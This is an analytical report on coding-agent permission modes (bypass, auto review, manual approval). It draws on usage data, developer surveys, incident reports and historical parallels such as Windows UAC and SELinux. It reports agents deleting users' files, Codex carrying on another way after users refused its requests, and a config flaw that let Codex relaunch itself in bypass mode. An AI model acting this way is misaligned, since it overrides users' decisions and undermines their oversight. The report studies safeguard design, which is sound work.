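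The 25% increase in pull requests is closer to a measure of volume, but Anthropic hasn't published how much the same people shipped before they switched. Customer accounts are better evidence of the effect. Zhou told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Zhou usually has three or four sessions running in auto mode at once. Evan Magnussen, the platform engineering manager at Garner Health, said the company's standardized development process was "really only possible because of auto mode", including research stages it couldn't run before.

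Nuro didn't allow bypass mode, which would also have let Zhou's agent work through the night. Auto mode therefore made unattended work acceptable to an employer that had ruled it out. This is a volume effect and an early sign of a norm shift. The extra exposure comes from people who would otherwise have stayed at their desks to answer prompts or left the work undone.

However, long runs were already getting longer before auto mode existed. According to the website jc-aiwiki, the February study found that the longest Claude Code turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. A company that only compared run lengths before and after the launch would therefore mistake this earlier trend for an effect of auto mode.

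Independent data show a similar pattern but don't establish its cause. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data from the software analytics company's customers, found that the longest turns with the model Opus 4.6 lasted a fairly steady 70 to 100 minutes. With the newer Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes before settling near 90 in late April. In 83% of the very longest turns, people were involved for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Jellyfish didn't report these figures by permission mode. Some of the long turns were mostly spent waiting for automated tests, which makes a turn longer but adds little risk.

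Baumann and colleagues found a larger change in how much work people delegate. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Per line, this code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities as code that people wrote. Auto mode doesn't review ordinary edits inside the project, so its classifier would miss most of these flaws. If fewer interruptions encourage people to delegate more of their code, these miss rates won't include some of the resulting harm.

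OpenAI's records show the same growth in Codex. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Auto-review became available partway through that period, but the paper doesn't separate results by permission mode.

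They also found that weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so at most a fifth of June's users can have been active in that first week of January. If Claude Code grew at a similar pace, its June bypass share mainly covers people who had no long-standing habit to change. Even a perfectly measured fall since January would then be partly due to beginners joining.

### What has appeared since August

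Anthropic doesn't appear to have published new usage shares for each permission mode since it made auto mode the default on 14 August. Its October update to the same announcement covers the extension to other Claude apps and adds no usage figures. OpenAI and Cursor haven't published what share of their users use each mode either. Any new figure for auto mode will be harder to interpret because it will include many people who never chose a setting. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode would be more useful because users still have to choose that mode. Anthropic must already have the data for this, since it calculated the 25% from the same records.

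Researchers outside the companies could study public settings files. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using them to compare projects that give agents high autonomy with projects that supervise agents closely. Some developers also publish their personal configuration files, which can include the mode in which Claude Code starts. The version history records every change and its date, so a researcher could count how many people switched from bypass mode to auto mode after March, how many switched to auto mode from manual review, and how many later moved from auto mode to bypass.

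No published study appears to have done this, but Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, show that the method is practical. They traced more than 159,000 revisions of files that run coding agents automatically on GitHub and recorded the safeguards each file declared. Those agents run with nobody present to answer a prompt, so the results don't apply to interactive sessions. A study of personal settings could still follow the same approach.

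Such a study might find too few changes. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found that 58% of agent configuration files in 10,008 public repositories had never been revised after their first version. Fewer than 1% declared any limits on permissions, although Madatha warns that the software that detected these limits was fragile. Most of these files give the agent project instructions, and developers may change their personal settings more often. The sample would also miss people who switch modes with a keystroke and never edit a file.

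The table lists the main figures and whether each identifies diversion from bypass.

| Figure | What it measures | Does it identify diversion from bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% rising to over 40% | Claude Code sessions with no manual approval, by user experience | No, it predates auto mode |
| 14.5% | Public settings files that allow any Python command (UpGuard) | No, it predates auto mode |
| 25% | Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode in June | No, there is no earlier figure and isolated machines count too |
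| 62% | Users who ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" | No, people who leave bypass mode still count |
| 49.5% | Command-line users with a shell allow rule | No, the rules remain after a switch to auto mode |
| 93%, later 97% | Permission prompts that users approved | No, bypass users see almost no prompts |
| 39% | Plans that users rejected | No, it concerns a different kind of decision |
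| Over half | Codex desktop tokens inside OpenAI that came from Auto-review | No, the users' earlier modes are unknown |
| 7% | Cursor Auto-review chats with an interruption | No, it measures only friction |
| Gusto's account | Why one company adopted auto mode | Partly, but without a count |
| 6.3% and 2.4% | Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm, manual and auto | No, there is no bypass group |
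| 25% more | Pull requests from auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans | No, it is a rough measure of volume |
| Nine times longer | Time between interruptions, compared with the previous default | No, it measures only friction |
| Over 10% | Codex users who run three or more agents at once in a week | No, there is no breakdown by mode |

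## Surveys, interviews and incident reports on why people bypass safeguards

People who skip a safeguard mostly say that it took too much effort or kept them from doing their work. A middle setting takes less effort than manual review, but people already in bypass mode see almost no prompts, so it saves them little effort. They will switch to it only if they want some protection and can still get their work done.

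### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that built Caper) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. Respondents were most careful about secrets and other sensitive files, but 21% said they often approved those actions without close review. The figure was 36% for internet access and connected services.

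Developers who reviewed code carefully were about as likely as others to approve actions without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers can read a code change at the end, in one place, but to answer a permission prompt they have to predict what a command will do while they are busy with something else. Those who inspected code changes line by line were more careful about four kinds of action, including destructive commands. Still, an employer that wanted to keep manual review for the developers who check actions carefully couldn't identify them by how well they review code.

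Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approvals either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve everything are also more likely to have had an incident of their own, so the gap doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

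Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it with other protections, and found none. Greater autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, but it was not associated with greater or lesser use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons.

These answers are an imperfect measure of carelessness. Approving a familiar test command without reading it closely is often sensible. The survey also had no question about allow rules, so a developer who had allowed every risky command in advance could truthfully report reading the few remaining prompts.

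### What developers want before they hand over more

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make people give their agents more autonomy, and sorted each of 175 written answers into one or more categories. Reliability was the most common, at 66%. Of all the answers, 35% asked for agents that show what they are doing and why (observable), 34% for limits on what agents can reach or do (bounded), and 19% for a way to undo mistakes (reversible). At least one of these last three appeared in 59% of answers.

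This suggests that many developers want limits they can rely on, which is encouraging for middle options. Current products only partly meet that demand. A sandbox sets limits but can't undo a deletion, and users may struggle to see why a reviewing model allowed an action.

However, the question was about granting *more* autonomy, so the answers describe what would persuade a cautious developer to move away from manual review. Someone who already runs everything in bypass mode has no more autonomy to grant and might answer quite differently.

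The wording also affected how much people seemed to care about limits. Ninety developers answered both the autonomy question and one asking for the one thing they would fix or add. Limits came up in 32% of their answers to the first but only 12% of their answers to the second, while reliability came up in more than 60% of answers to each. A company that acted on its users' most urgent requests would probably work on reliability first.

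### Deadlines, familiar prompts and sandboxes

The interviews by Salerno and colleagues give more detail on how people come to stop reading. They spoke to 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions.

Time pressure was one reason. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. A third complained about having to click every ten seconds, which "defeats the point of being faster", and sometimes went straight to bypass mode. The developers of these tools also describe friction leading users to bypass mode, but this interviewee's experience is one person's account.

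Repetition was another reason. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that tools shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

People were also less cautious when they thought the agent's environment was safe. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Three interviewees paid less attention because they relied on the sandbox around the agent, which is reasonable only if the sandbox contains nothing they need to keep.

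Some 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each request. If they read the requests, they are the ones who could lose protection by moving to a middle option.

Respondents' answers may not reflect what they do, though. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Even 47.7% seems high, given that testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

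### What 290 reports of damaged files contain

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a common nickname for bypass mode. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Two thirds of the reports involve Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

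Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing that it had caused harm. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss.

The way users approved actions played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the action was approved automatically. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information. Six reports involved both problems. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A user who reviews such a prompt manually still has little chance of catching the danger.

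Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. The incident reports fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. For example, a report of a deleted folder can show that approval was automatic, but not why the user chose that setting.

The reports are better evidence that restrictive safeguards can also cause trouble. In 41 reports, a sandbox did not suit the work, for instance because it blocked a test suite, a project build or access to a graphics processor. Many products then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push people to turn the sandbox off entirely. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A middle option that relies on a sandbox could lead users to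 turn safeguards off in the same way.

### Why the reports can't give a risk for each mode

Automatic approval was involved in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode in June. The similarity is not good evidence that bypass mode is about as safe as the alternatives, because the reports and the session count cover different products and periods, and automatic approval can come from an allow rule as well as from bypass mode.

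Almost any conclusion is possible without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Suppose each report represents one harmful session and there were a million sessions in total. The table shows how the risk depends on the share of sessions that had automatic approval.

| Share of sessions with automatic approval | Harmful sessions per 100,000 with automatic approval | Harmful sessions per 100,000 without it |
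|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 23 |
| 25% | 32 | 28 |
| 50% | 16 | 42 |

The same 290 reports could make automatic approval look more than three times as dangerous as the alternative, or less than half as dangerous.

A count of sessions still wouldn't be enough, because people report some kinds of harm more often than others. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issue trackers, where users mainly report product faults. Deleting a folder after the user refused permission is clearly a fault, but users who lose a folder in bypass mode may blame only themselves and not report it. On the other hand, people may post about dramatic losses in bypass mode on social media because they make good stories.

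The collection also ends in the month auto mode launched, so it can't show whether automated review reduced the number of accidents. It is mainly useful to designers as a list of failures to prevent.

### Passwords and the limits of patience

Researchers found similar causes in offices long before coding agents existed. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) reports on 139 questionnaires about passwords and interviews with 30 people at a technology company and a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, but the rest left the question blank, so the true share may have been higher.

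Some people bypassed password rules because following them took too much effort. Those who had to change several passwords every month couldn't remember them, so they wrote them down or chose ones that were easy to guess, and the rule weakened the security it was meant to improve. Others bypassed rules that conflicted with their jobs. Employees who worked as a team thought individual passwords made no sense, and some shared theirs with colleagues.

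The third cause was that many people saw no threat. They assumed that an attacker would have to target them personally and that nobody would bother. But at the construction company, where security was weak and the dangers were easy to see, people took very good care of their own passwords. They also objected to the company's policy of sharing passwords for personal information such as email.

Adams and Sasse also report that once people had to get around one password rule, they had less respect for the others, and some came to see all password rules as pointless. Developers who resent needless prompts might likewise come to distrust an agent's other safeguards.

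In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) developed such observations into a general account. They asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves, along with what they thought it did for the company. According to Beautement and colleagues, people comply up to a point, after which their compliance declines. The researchers call this limited willingness the compliance budget and recommend that companies use it where compliance matters most.

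For coding agents, this supports asking the user before changing a production server but not before running a routine test. It also suggests that when a reviewing model blocks a harmless action, it uses up some of the user's willingness to comply, even if the delay is short. If the budget covers all security tasks, a developer who has spent the morning resetting passwords may have less patience for prompts in the afternoon.

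The idea is easier to apply after the fact than in advance. We can say that a developer who keeps answering prompts had some budget left, and that one who switches to bypass mode had run out. A designer can't determine from seventeen interviews whether the limit is five prompts a day or fifty.

### Workarounds by people who care about security

People who bypass a rule may still care about the danger it guards against. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. All of them knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. Yet 47 described security measures that slowed their work, 53 described measures that blocked it, and 43 had responded to being blocked by working outside the rules.

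Many of these employees replaced the official safeguard with one of their own. One who didn't have an encrypted memory stick moved files on an ordinary one and deleted the copy afterwards. Kirlappos and colleagues call such measures shadow security. A developer who runs bypass mode after saving the project to version control is doing much the same thing. These precautions may be good ones, but they can also create false confidence. A saved copy doesn't help if the agent uploads a password, and someone may still be able to recover a file deleted from a memory stick.

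The main cause here was conflict with the job. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*. They examined 126 employees' reasons for breaking security rules and found that the key one was a perceived conflict with productive work. The two analyses come from overlapping teams, so they support each other less than two unrelated studies would.

Distrust played a smaller part, though it may have made the other problems worse. Eight employees said that nobody seemed to act on the security concerns they reported. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that frustration with burdensome measures can also discourage people from following the easy ones.

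Colleagues taught each other workarounds. When the company's filters blocked incoming documents, one employee asked senders to disguise the file type, and called this "the first trick that was taught to me". Bypass mode could spread through a software team the same way. A new developer who learned it from a colleague on the first day may never have grown tired of approval prompts, so a setting with fewer prompts wouldn't address their reason for using it. Persuading the rest of the team to stop using it might work better.

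### Nurses who scanned the doorframe

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) is especially useful because the researchers watched people as well as questioning them. At the five hospitals they studied, nurses were supposed to scan the barcodes on each medicine and on the patient's wristband, and the system warned them if the two didn't match.

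Koppel and colleagues identified 15 kinds of workaround. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts and supply cupboards, or wore them on their sleeves, so they could scan the barcode without going to the bedside. Some prepared medicines for several patients at once. In one month at four of the hospitals, staff overrode the check for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients.

The researchers listed 31 probable causes, many of which had little to do with motivation. Wristbands were wet or chewed, batteries died, and some computer carts were too large for the patients' rooms. Some medicine barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. In an emergency, skipping the scan could also be the right decision.

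The reasons staff recorded would have been very misleading on their own. Of the 31,772 medicine overrides with a usable reason, staff logged 24,620 (77%) as failed scans and attributed only 35 to scanning being slower or more difficult than other methods. But after observing and interviewing staff, Koppel and colleagues connected slow or difficult procedures to 14 of the 15 workarounds.

The copied barcodes were even harder to find in the records, because scanning a copy on a doorframe looked like a successful check rather than an override. Similarly, when a developer approves a command without reading it, the record shows only an ordinary approval.

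Some nurses also stopped reading medicine labels because they trusted the scanner to catch mistakes. Automated review could similarly lead developers to give less thought to what they ask an agent to do. Still, a safeguard can make people safer even if they often work around it. In a single year at the four hospitals, 23,828 barcode warnings apparently led staff to change what they were about to do.

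These problems also occurred with later equipment. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review of interviews and observations in hospitals, reports that interruptions and a poor fit with clinical work can still undermine the benefits of scanning.

### How far to trust people's own explanations

People can reliably report some of their reasons for bypassing safeguards. If a developer says a sandbox broke the build, there is little reason to doubt it, and a designer needs only a few such reports to know the problem exists. Interviews are also the best way to discover causes nobody had thought of, such as the computer carts that didn't fit through the door.

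People are much less reliable about how often they read prompts, because they may not remember or may not want to admit that they skip them. They may also choose the explanation that sounds most respectable. For example, they may blame the product for showing too many prompts rather than admit that they didn't think about the risk.

Both surveys also relied on volunteers, so their percentages can't be used to estimate what share of all developers bypass safeguards for a particular reason. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that looked careless, duplicated or fake. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which may attract people with strong opinions about permissions.

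Even an accurate explanation of why someone stopped using manual review doesn't establish what would bring them back. A commuter who bought a car because the bus was slow won't necessarily sell it when the bus gets faster.

### Whether less friction brings people back from bypass

A middle option affects manual reviewers and bypass users very differently. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to three. If each takes half a minute, the time spent on them falls from six hours to 90 seconds.

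Switching to the middle option therefore saves a manual reviewer almost six hours but takes a bypass user 90 seconds longer. That is a very small delay for the added protection, but bypass users still save no time by switching. If people responded only to the time saved, the middle option would attract all the manual reviewers and none of the bypass users.

Some users who bypass safeguards do care about protection, and for them 90 seconds is a small burden. The interviewee who hated clicking every ten seconds seems to be one of them, since he or she also described running agents and hoping for the best. Effort was what kept people like this from using safeguards, and automated review removes nearly all of that effort.

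Someone who sees no risk has no reason to spend even 90 seconds on a safeguard. Such people appear to be a minority among developers, since 62% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. But greater concern wasn't associated with greater use of safeguards in any of 80 comparisons, so concern alone probably wouldn't move many people out of bypass mode.

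Some interruptions also cause much longer delays than average. If an agent stops for approval at 2 a.m. and its user is asleep until 8, it loses six hours of work. People who want overnight jobs to run at full speed could reasonably prefer bypass mode to a setting that rarely stops, especially if they have a morning deadline.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't help people whose work the safeguard blocks. A nurse couldn't scan an unreadable wristband however few warnings the system gave, and a developer whose tests fail in the sandbox has to change the sandbox or work outside it. Zhong and colleagues took a different approach with YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent change files freely but holds the changes back until the user accepts them. It also asks the user before the agent reads something sensitive.

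On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as those with ordinary safeguards (99%) and needed the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS comes close to the bounded, observable and reversible autonomy that developers asked for, at least for files. It can't reverse a payment or message the agent has already sent. The tests measured how well YoloFS worked, not whether people who bypass safeguards would choose it.

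Distrust may be the hardest cause to remove. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Automated review doesn't solve this, because an agent in auto mode also looks for another approach after a block. Users who come to believe that a refusal changes nothing will find a safeguard with fewer prompts just as pointless as one with many.

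## Earlier software that added a middle setting

Other software makers faced the same problem long before coding agents existed. Windows, Linux, smartphones and hospital prescribing systems all had safeguards that were close to all-or-nothing, and later gained a middle setting. The best signs that people returned to a safeguard they had switched off come from Linux, though only from developers' own accounts. In Windows, the middle setting was also the new default, so its clearest effect was fewer checks for people who had kept them on.

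| Safeguard | Before | Added later | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows User Account Control | A prompt for every system change, or none | Prompts only when a program makes the change | The middle became the default, and "off" became easier to find |
| SELinux in Fedora | Limits on every program, or none | Limits on a few system services | SELinux came on by default |
| Phone location | Always or never | Only while using the app | Later versions took "always" out of the first prompt |
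| Hospital drug alerts | The same kind of alert for every interaction | Alerts graded by severity | The comparison is between two hospitals |

### Vista's prompts

In the 2000s, most programs on a Windows computer could change the whole system. Fathi's *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's engineering blog, reports that 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which runs programs with ordinary rights and shows a prompt when one needs more. According to DeVaan's *Update on UAC*, Vista had only the equivalents of "Always Notify" and "Never Notify", and made "Never Notify" hard to choose.

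Many people hated the prompts. Users approved 89% of them in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. Fathi worried that users were responding out of habit. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared.

Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) used data from nine million sessions and found that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions in late 2007, up from 84%. This contradicted the magazine Maximum PC's claim that most users turned UAC off almost immediately. The 12% of sessions without UAC is about half the share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode in June 2026. Vista users also had less reason to turn prompts off than Claude Code users, since early on only half of Vista sessions included any.

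The share of sessions with UAC off fell from 16% to 12% before Windows had a middle setting. One possible reason is that software makers were rewriting their programs to need fewer administrator rights. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that caused prompts had dropped from 775,312 to 168,149, and the share of sessions with a prompt had dropped from 50% to 33%. But much of that improvement may have come after the 12% was measured.

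The share of users with UAC off could also have fallen because new users kept the default, without anyone turning UAC back on. Either way, the decline began before Windows 7 added the middle setting, so simply comparing Vista with Windows 7 would overstate the setting's effect.

### Four levels in Windows 7

Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a follow-up post, describes the four levels that replaced Vista's two choices:

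- **Always notify** prompts for every change to the system, as Vista did.
- **Notify only when programs make changes** leaves out prompts when users change Windows settings themselves. This was the new default.
- **The same, without the secure desktop** shows those prompts on the ordinary screen, where another program might be able to fake the user's response.
- **Never notify** turns UAC off.

Before settling on the default, Microsoft split ordinary users into two equal groups, one set to "Always Notify" and the other to the new middle level. DeVaan reports that people found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions at "Always Notify" and 4% at the middle level. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in how often malware got onto the two groups' machines.

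No coding-agent company has published a test this close to a trial of which setting people choose. Microsoft could have counted how many people in each group switched to "Never Notify", which would have been direct evidence of whether a middle setting keeps people from turning a safeguard off. DeVaan's account doesn't include that count, the size of the groups or how Microsoft assigned people to them.

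The malware result is weak evidence that the middle level was as safe. Microsoft counted only infections that its own Defender software had cleaned, so the count left out malware that Defender missed. UAC also acts mostly after malware has reached the computer, so a weaker setting might allow more damage per infection without increasing the number of infections.

### Other changes in the same release

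Windows 7 also reduced prompts through changes that had little to do with the slider. In 2009, Computerworld quoted a Microsoft director who expected 29% fewer prompts than in Vista and said the company had reduced "16 different points of prompting". For example, users could look at their firewall settings without approving anything. These changes could have kept people from turning UAC off even without a middle level.

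The middle level, however, mainly exempted Windows' own components, which had caused about 40% of the prompts. Most prompts came from other companies' programs, so someone who had switched UAC off because one accounting program needed approval every morning would still get that prompt at the middle level.

Windows 7 also made UAC easier to turn off. Fathi had admitted that the switch was hard to find in Vista. In Windows 7, users could open the slider from the Start menu's search box or directly from a prompt, so someone annoyed by a prompt could reach "Never notify" in seconds. By contrast, the checkbox on Cursor's approval prompt takes an annoyed user to the middle option. Two products with similar middle settings can therefore have opposite effects on bypass use, depending on which setting the prompt leads to.

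### Who moved in Windows

Most of the shift away from the strictest setting happened without users deciding to change it. UAC had been on in 88% of Vista's consumer sessions, and anyone who moved from Vista's default to Windows 7's got fewer checks. According to DeVaan, some people planned to set their own computers back to "Always Notify", and administrators could enforce that level on company machines. Microsoft didn't report in its posts how many people or administrators did so.

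In a rough calculation with 88 sessions at the strict level and 12 with UAC off, harm would rise slightly if the new default moved all the strict sessions to the middle, even if all 12 "off" sessions moved there too. This assumes the miss rates from the earlier break-even example, which are 5% for careful reviewers, 17% for the middle option and 100% with no safeguard. At those rates, about 13 sessions would have to leave "off" to compensate, but there were only 12. People who approved prompts by reflex would change the result completely, since they had little protection to lose.

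The figures on how many users turned UAC off completely are even harder to use. Computerworld reported in *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* that UAC was off on nearly 23% of the PCs that Microsoft had found infected with certain rootkits and worms on a single day. Microsoft gave no figure for PCs overall. If UAC was still off on 12% of all PCs, as it was under Vista, the infection rate would have been about 2.2 times as high on those PCs as on PCs with UAC on. But some malware turned UAC off after it arrived, which would produce the same pattern even if leaving UAC on prevented no infections. Comparing the 23% with Vista's 12% therefore can't show whether more users turned UAC off after the middle setting was added.

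Microsoft hoped that more people would eventually use standard accounts, which can't change the system without an administrator's password. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov, in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010), studied 45 users of Vista and Windows 7 and found that all of them used administrator accounts. The sample was small, but it gives no sign that people were moving to standard accounts.

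### How much the middle level protected

Critics argued that the middle level was much weaker than its position on the slider suggested. *There are really only two effectively distinct settings for the UAC slider* (2016), a Microsoft blog post, calls the two settings "Always notify" and "Meh". At the middle levels, Windows gives many of its own components administrator rights without prompting the user, so a hostile program that takes control of one of these trusted components can gain those rights without a prompt too.

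Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, accepted in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that this was possible but thought it made little difference. He had publicly demonstrated that malware could also get administrator rights at the strict level. For example, it could wait for the user to install something and replace the installer with a malicious file of the same name. The user would see the expected prompt and approve it. He concluded that, against malware, the new default was "no more or less secure" than Vista's.

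Moving people from "off" to the middle setting achieved almost nothing if the critics were right, but if Russinovich was right, nobody lost protection against malware by leaving the strict level.

Both views concern malware written to get around UAC. Ordinary programs that made unwanted changes without trying to hide them still caused a prompt at the middle level. Turning UAC off also disabled Protected Mode, a feature that made it harder for malware that had infected Internet Explorer to change the user's settings. Even if the critics were right about determined attackers, the middle level was safer than "off" in at least some cases.

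A test by the antivirus company Sophos seemed to support the critics, but it doesn't establish that "Always notify" would have caught more malware than the default level. According to eWeek's *Windows 7 UAC Is Ineffective Security Solution for Malware, Sophos Says*, seven of ten malware samples ran at the default level without causing a prompt, one caused a prompt, and two didn't work on Windows 7. Malware can steal or delete a user's files without administrator rights, and UAC doesn't prompt for that at any level. Sophos also had a commercial interest in the result because it sold antivirus software.

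The most easily avoided flaw was in the test version of Windows 7, where a program could turn UAC off without the user's approval. A middle setting protects very little if the software it restricts can turn it off. DeVaan defended the behavior because malware would already have to be running on the computer to use it. Readers replied that they wanted only one more prompt, for changes to the UAC level itself. Computerworld reports that Microsoft promised the same month to make the feature more secure. OpenAI's researchers found a similar flaw in the configuration file that let Codex launch a second copy of itself in bypass mode.

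Microsoft refused a popular, long-standing request to let users exempt particular programs from prompts, much as developers now write allow rules for coding agents. Russinovich explained that software makers would have their installers add their own programs to the exemption list, and would then have no reason to make them work with ordinary rights. The prompts annoyed those companies' customers, which put pressure on the companies. That pressure probably helped reduce the number of programs that caused prompts, which benefited people at the strict level too.

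Coding agents have no direct equivalent, because a developer's annoyance at a prompt for `npm test` gives nobody else a reason to make the command safer. Agent makers can still reduce unnecessary prompts themselves, as Microsoft did with its own components.

### The return of stricter prompts

Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) describes an alternative to the silent approvals that Microsoft introduced in 2009. The new feature makes users authorize every administrator action, preferably with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Windows then carries out the action through a separate hidden account. Microsoft acknowledged that malware could exploit the silent approvals and that users might see more prompts with the new feature.

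Microsoft said in May 2025 that it aimed to turn Administrator Protection on by default "very soon", but it disabled the feature in January 2026 because of a reliability problem. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) announced that the rollout was beginning, with the feature off by default. Microsoft had called Administrator Protection a new security boundary in its 2025 post, but it said in the 2026 notes that the feature isn't formally classified as one.

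The delay shows how hard it can be to tighten a setting once software depends on it. Microsoft's own programming tool, Visual Studio, has compatibility problems when it runs with administrator rights under the new feature. Companies that build their work around unattended agents may likewise find it expensive to return to manual review, even if they later learn that automated review misses more than they thought. Unattended use would then remain the norm because their systems depend on it, whatever people think of the risk.

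Early data on Administrator Protection will also be hard to apply to ordinary users. Someone has to turn the feature on through management tools, so its first users will mostly work for organizations that already wanted stricter security.

### Fedora replaces a strict policy with a narrow one

SELinux is a security system for Linux that limits what each program may do, even when the user running it has full rights. It blocks forbidden actions without asking the user, but people can still get tired of it when it stops their software from working.

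Fedora, a free version of Linux backed by the software company Red Hat, tried SELinux in 2004 in test releases of Fedora Core 2. The original "strict" policy covered everything on the system. Walsh (2004), of Red Hat, reported in *What is SELinux targeted policy?* that the team found hundreds of problems with this policy. SELinux also conflicted with the rest of the system when users had customized their machines in unexpected ways.

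Many people responded by turning SELinux off. Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, reported after talking with colleagues at Red Hat that "a high percentage of Fedora developers" had disabled it during testing. Walters thought many other testers had probably done the same.

Fedora then changed both the policy and the default. In the finished Fedora Core 2, users had to ask for SELinux during installation, according to Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux*. Fedora Core 3 turned it on by default but used a new "targeted" policy, which restricted only some common system services, such as the web server. The targeted policy did not restrict anything users ran after logging in. The strict policy was still available, as Edge (2004) explained on the Linux news site LWN.

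According to a message from November 2004, many developers had turned SELinux off under the strict policy, but with the targeted policy "they are using it more and more". Vander Stichele (2004) quoted the message and agreed with it in *first encounters with SELINUX, with some suggestions*. Of all these cases, this is the most direct description of a middle setting keeping people from turning a safeguard off. A middle setting is meant to reach people like these developers, who had tried the safeguard and rejected it.

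The evidence is still only a few people's impressions, without a count. The new default makes it harder to interpret, because developers who installed Fedora Core 3 got SELinux back automatically. They could have left it on because the targeted policy caused too little trouble to be worth turning off, even if they didn't prefer it to no policy.

Few people could have lost protection when Fedora moved from the strict policy to the targeted one, because the final release of Fedora Core 2 had left SELinux off unless users turned it on. This gave Fedora a great advantage over Windows 7, where most people started with the strict setting. Fedora could make a much weaker policy the default and still increase protection for nearly everyone who installed it.

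Vander Stichele wrote that "lots of people" still turned SELinux off completely because of their experience with the strict policy, and asked Fedora's developers to make the difference between the policies clear. The same could happen with coding agents. A developer who gave up on permission prompts in 2025 may have made bypass mode part of a startup command and never looked at the menu where auto mode appeared. A better middle option won't change what that developer does unless something also interrupts the habit.

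How much protection the targeted policy kept depended on the machine. Attackers usually reach a public web server through the services the policy covered. The policy did much less for someone who downloaded a malicious program and ran it from their own account. It also would not have restricted a coding agent started from that account.

### Phone location and drug alerts

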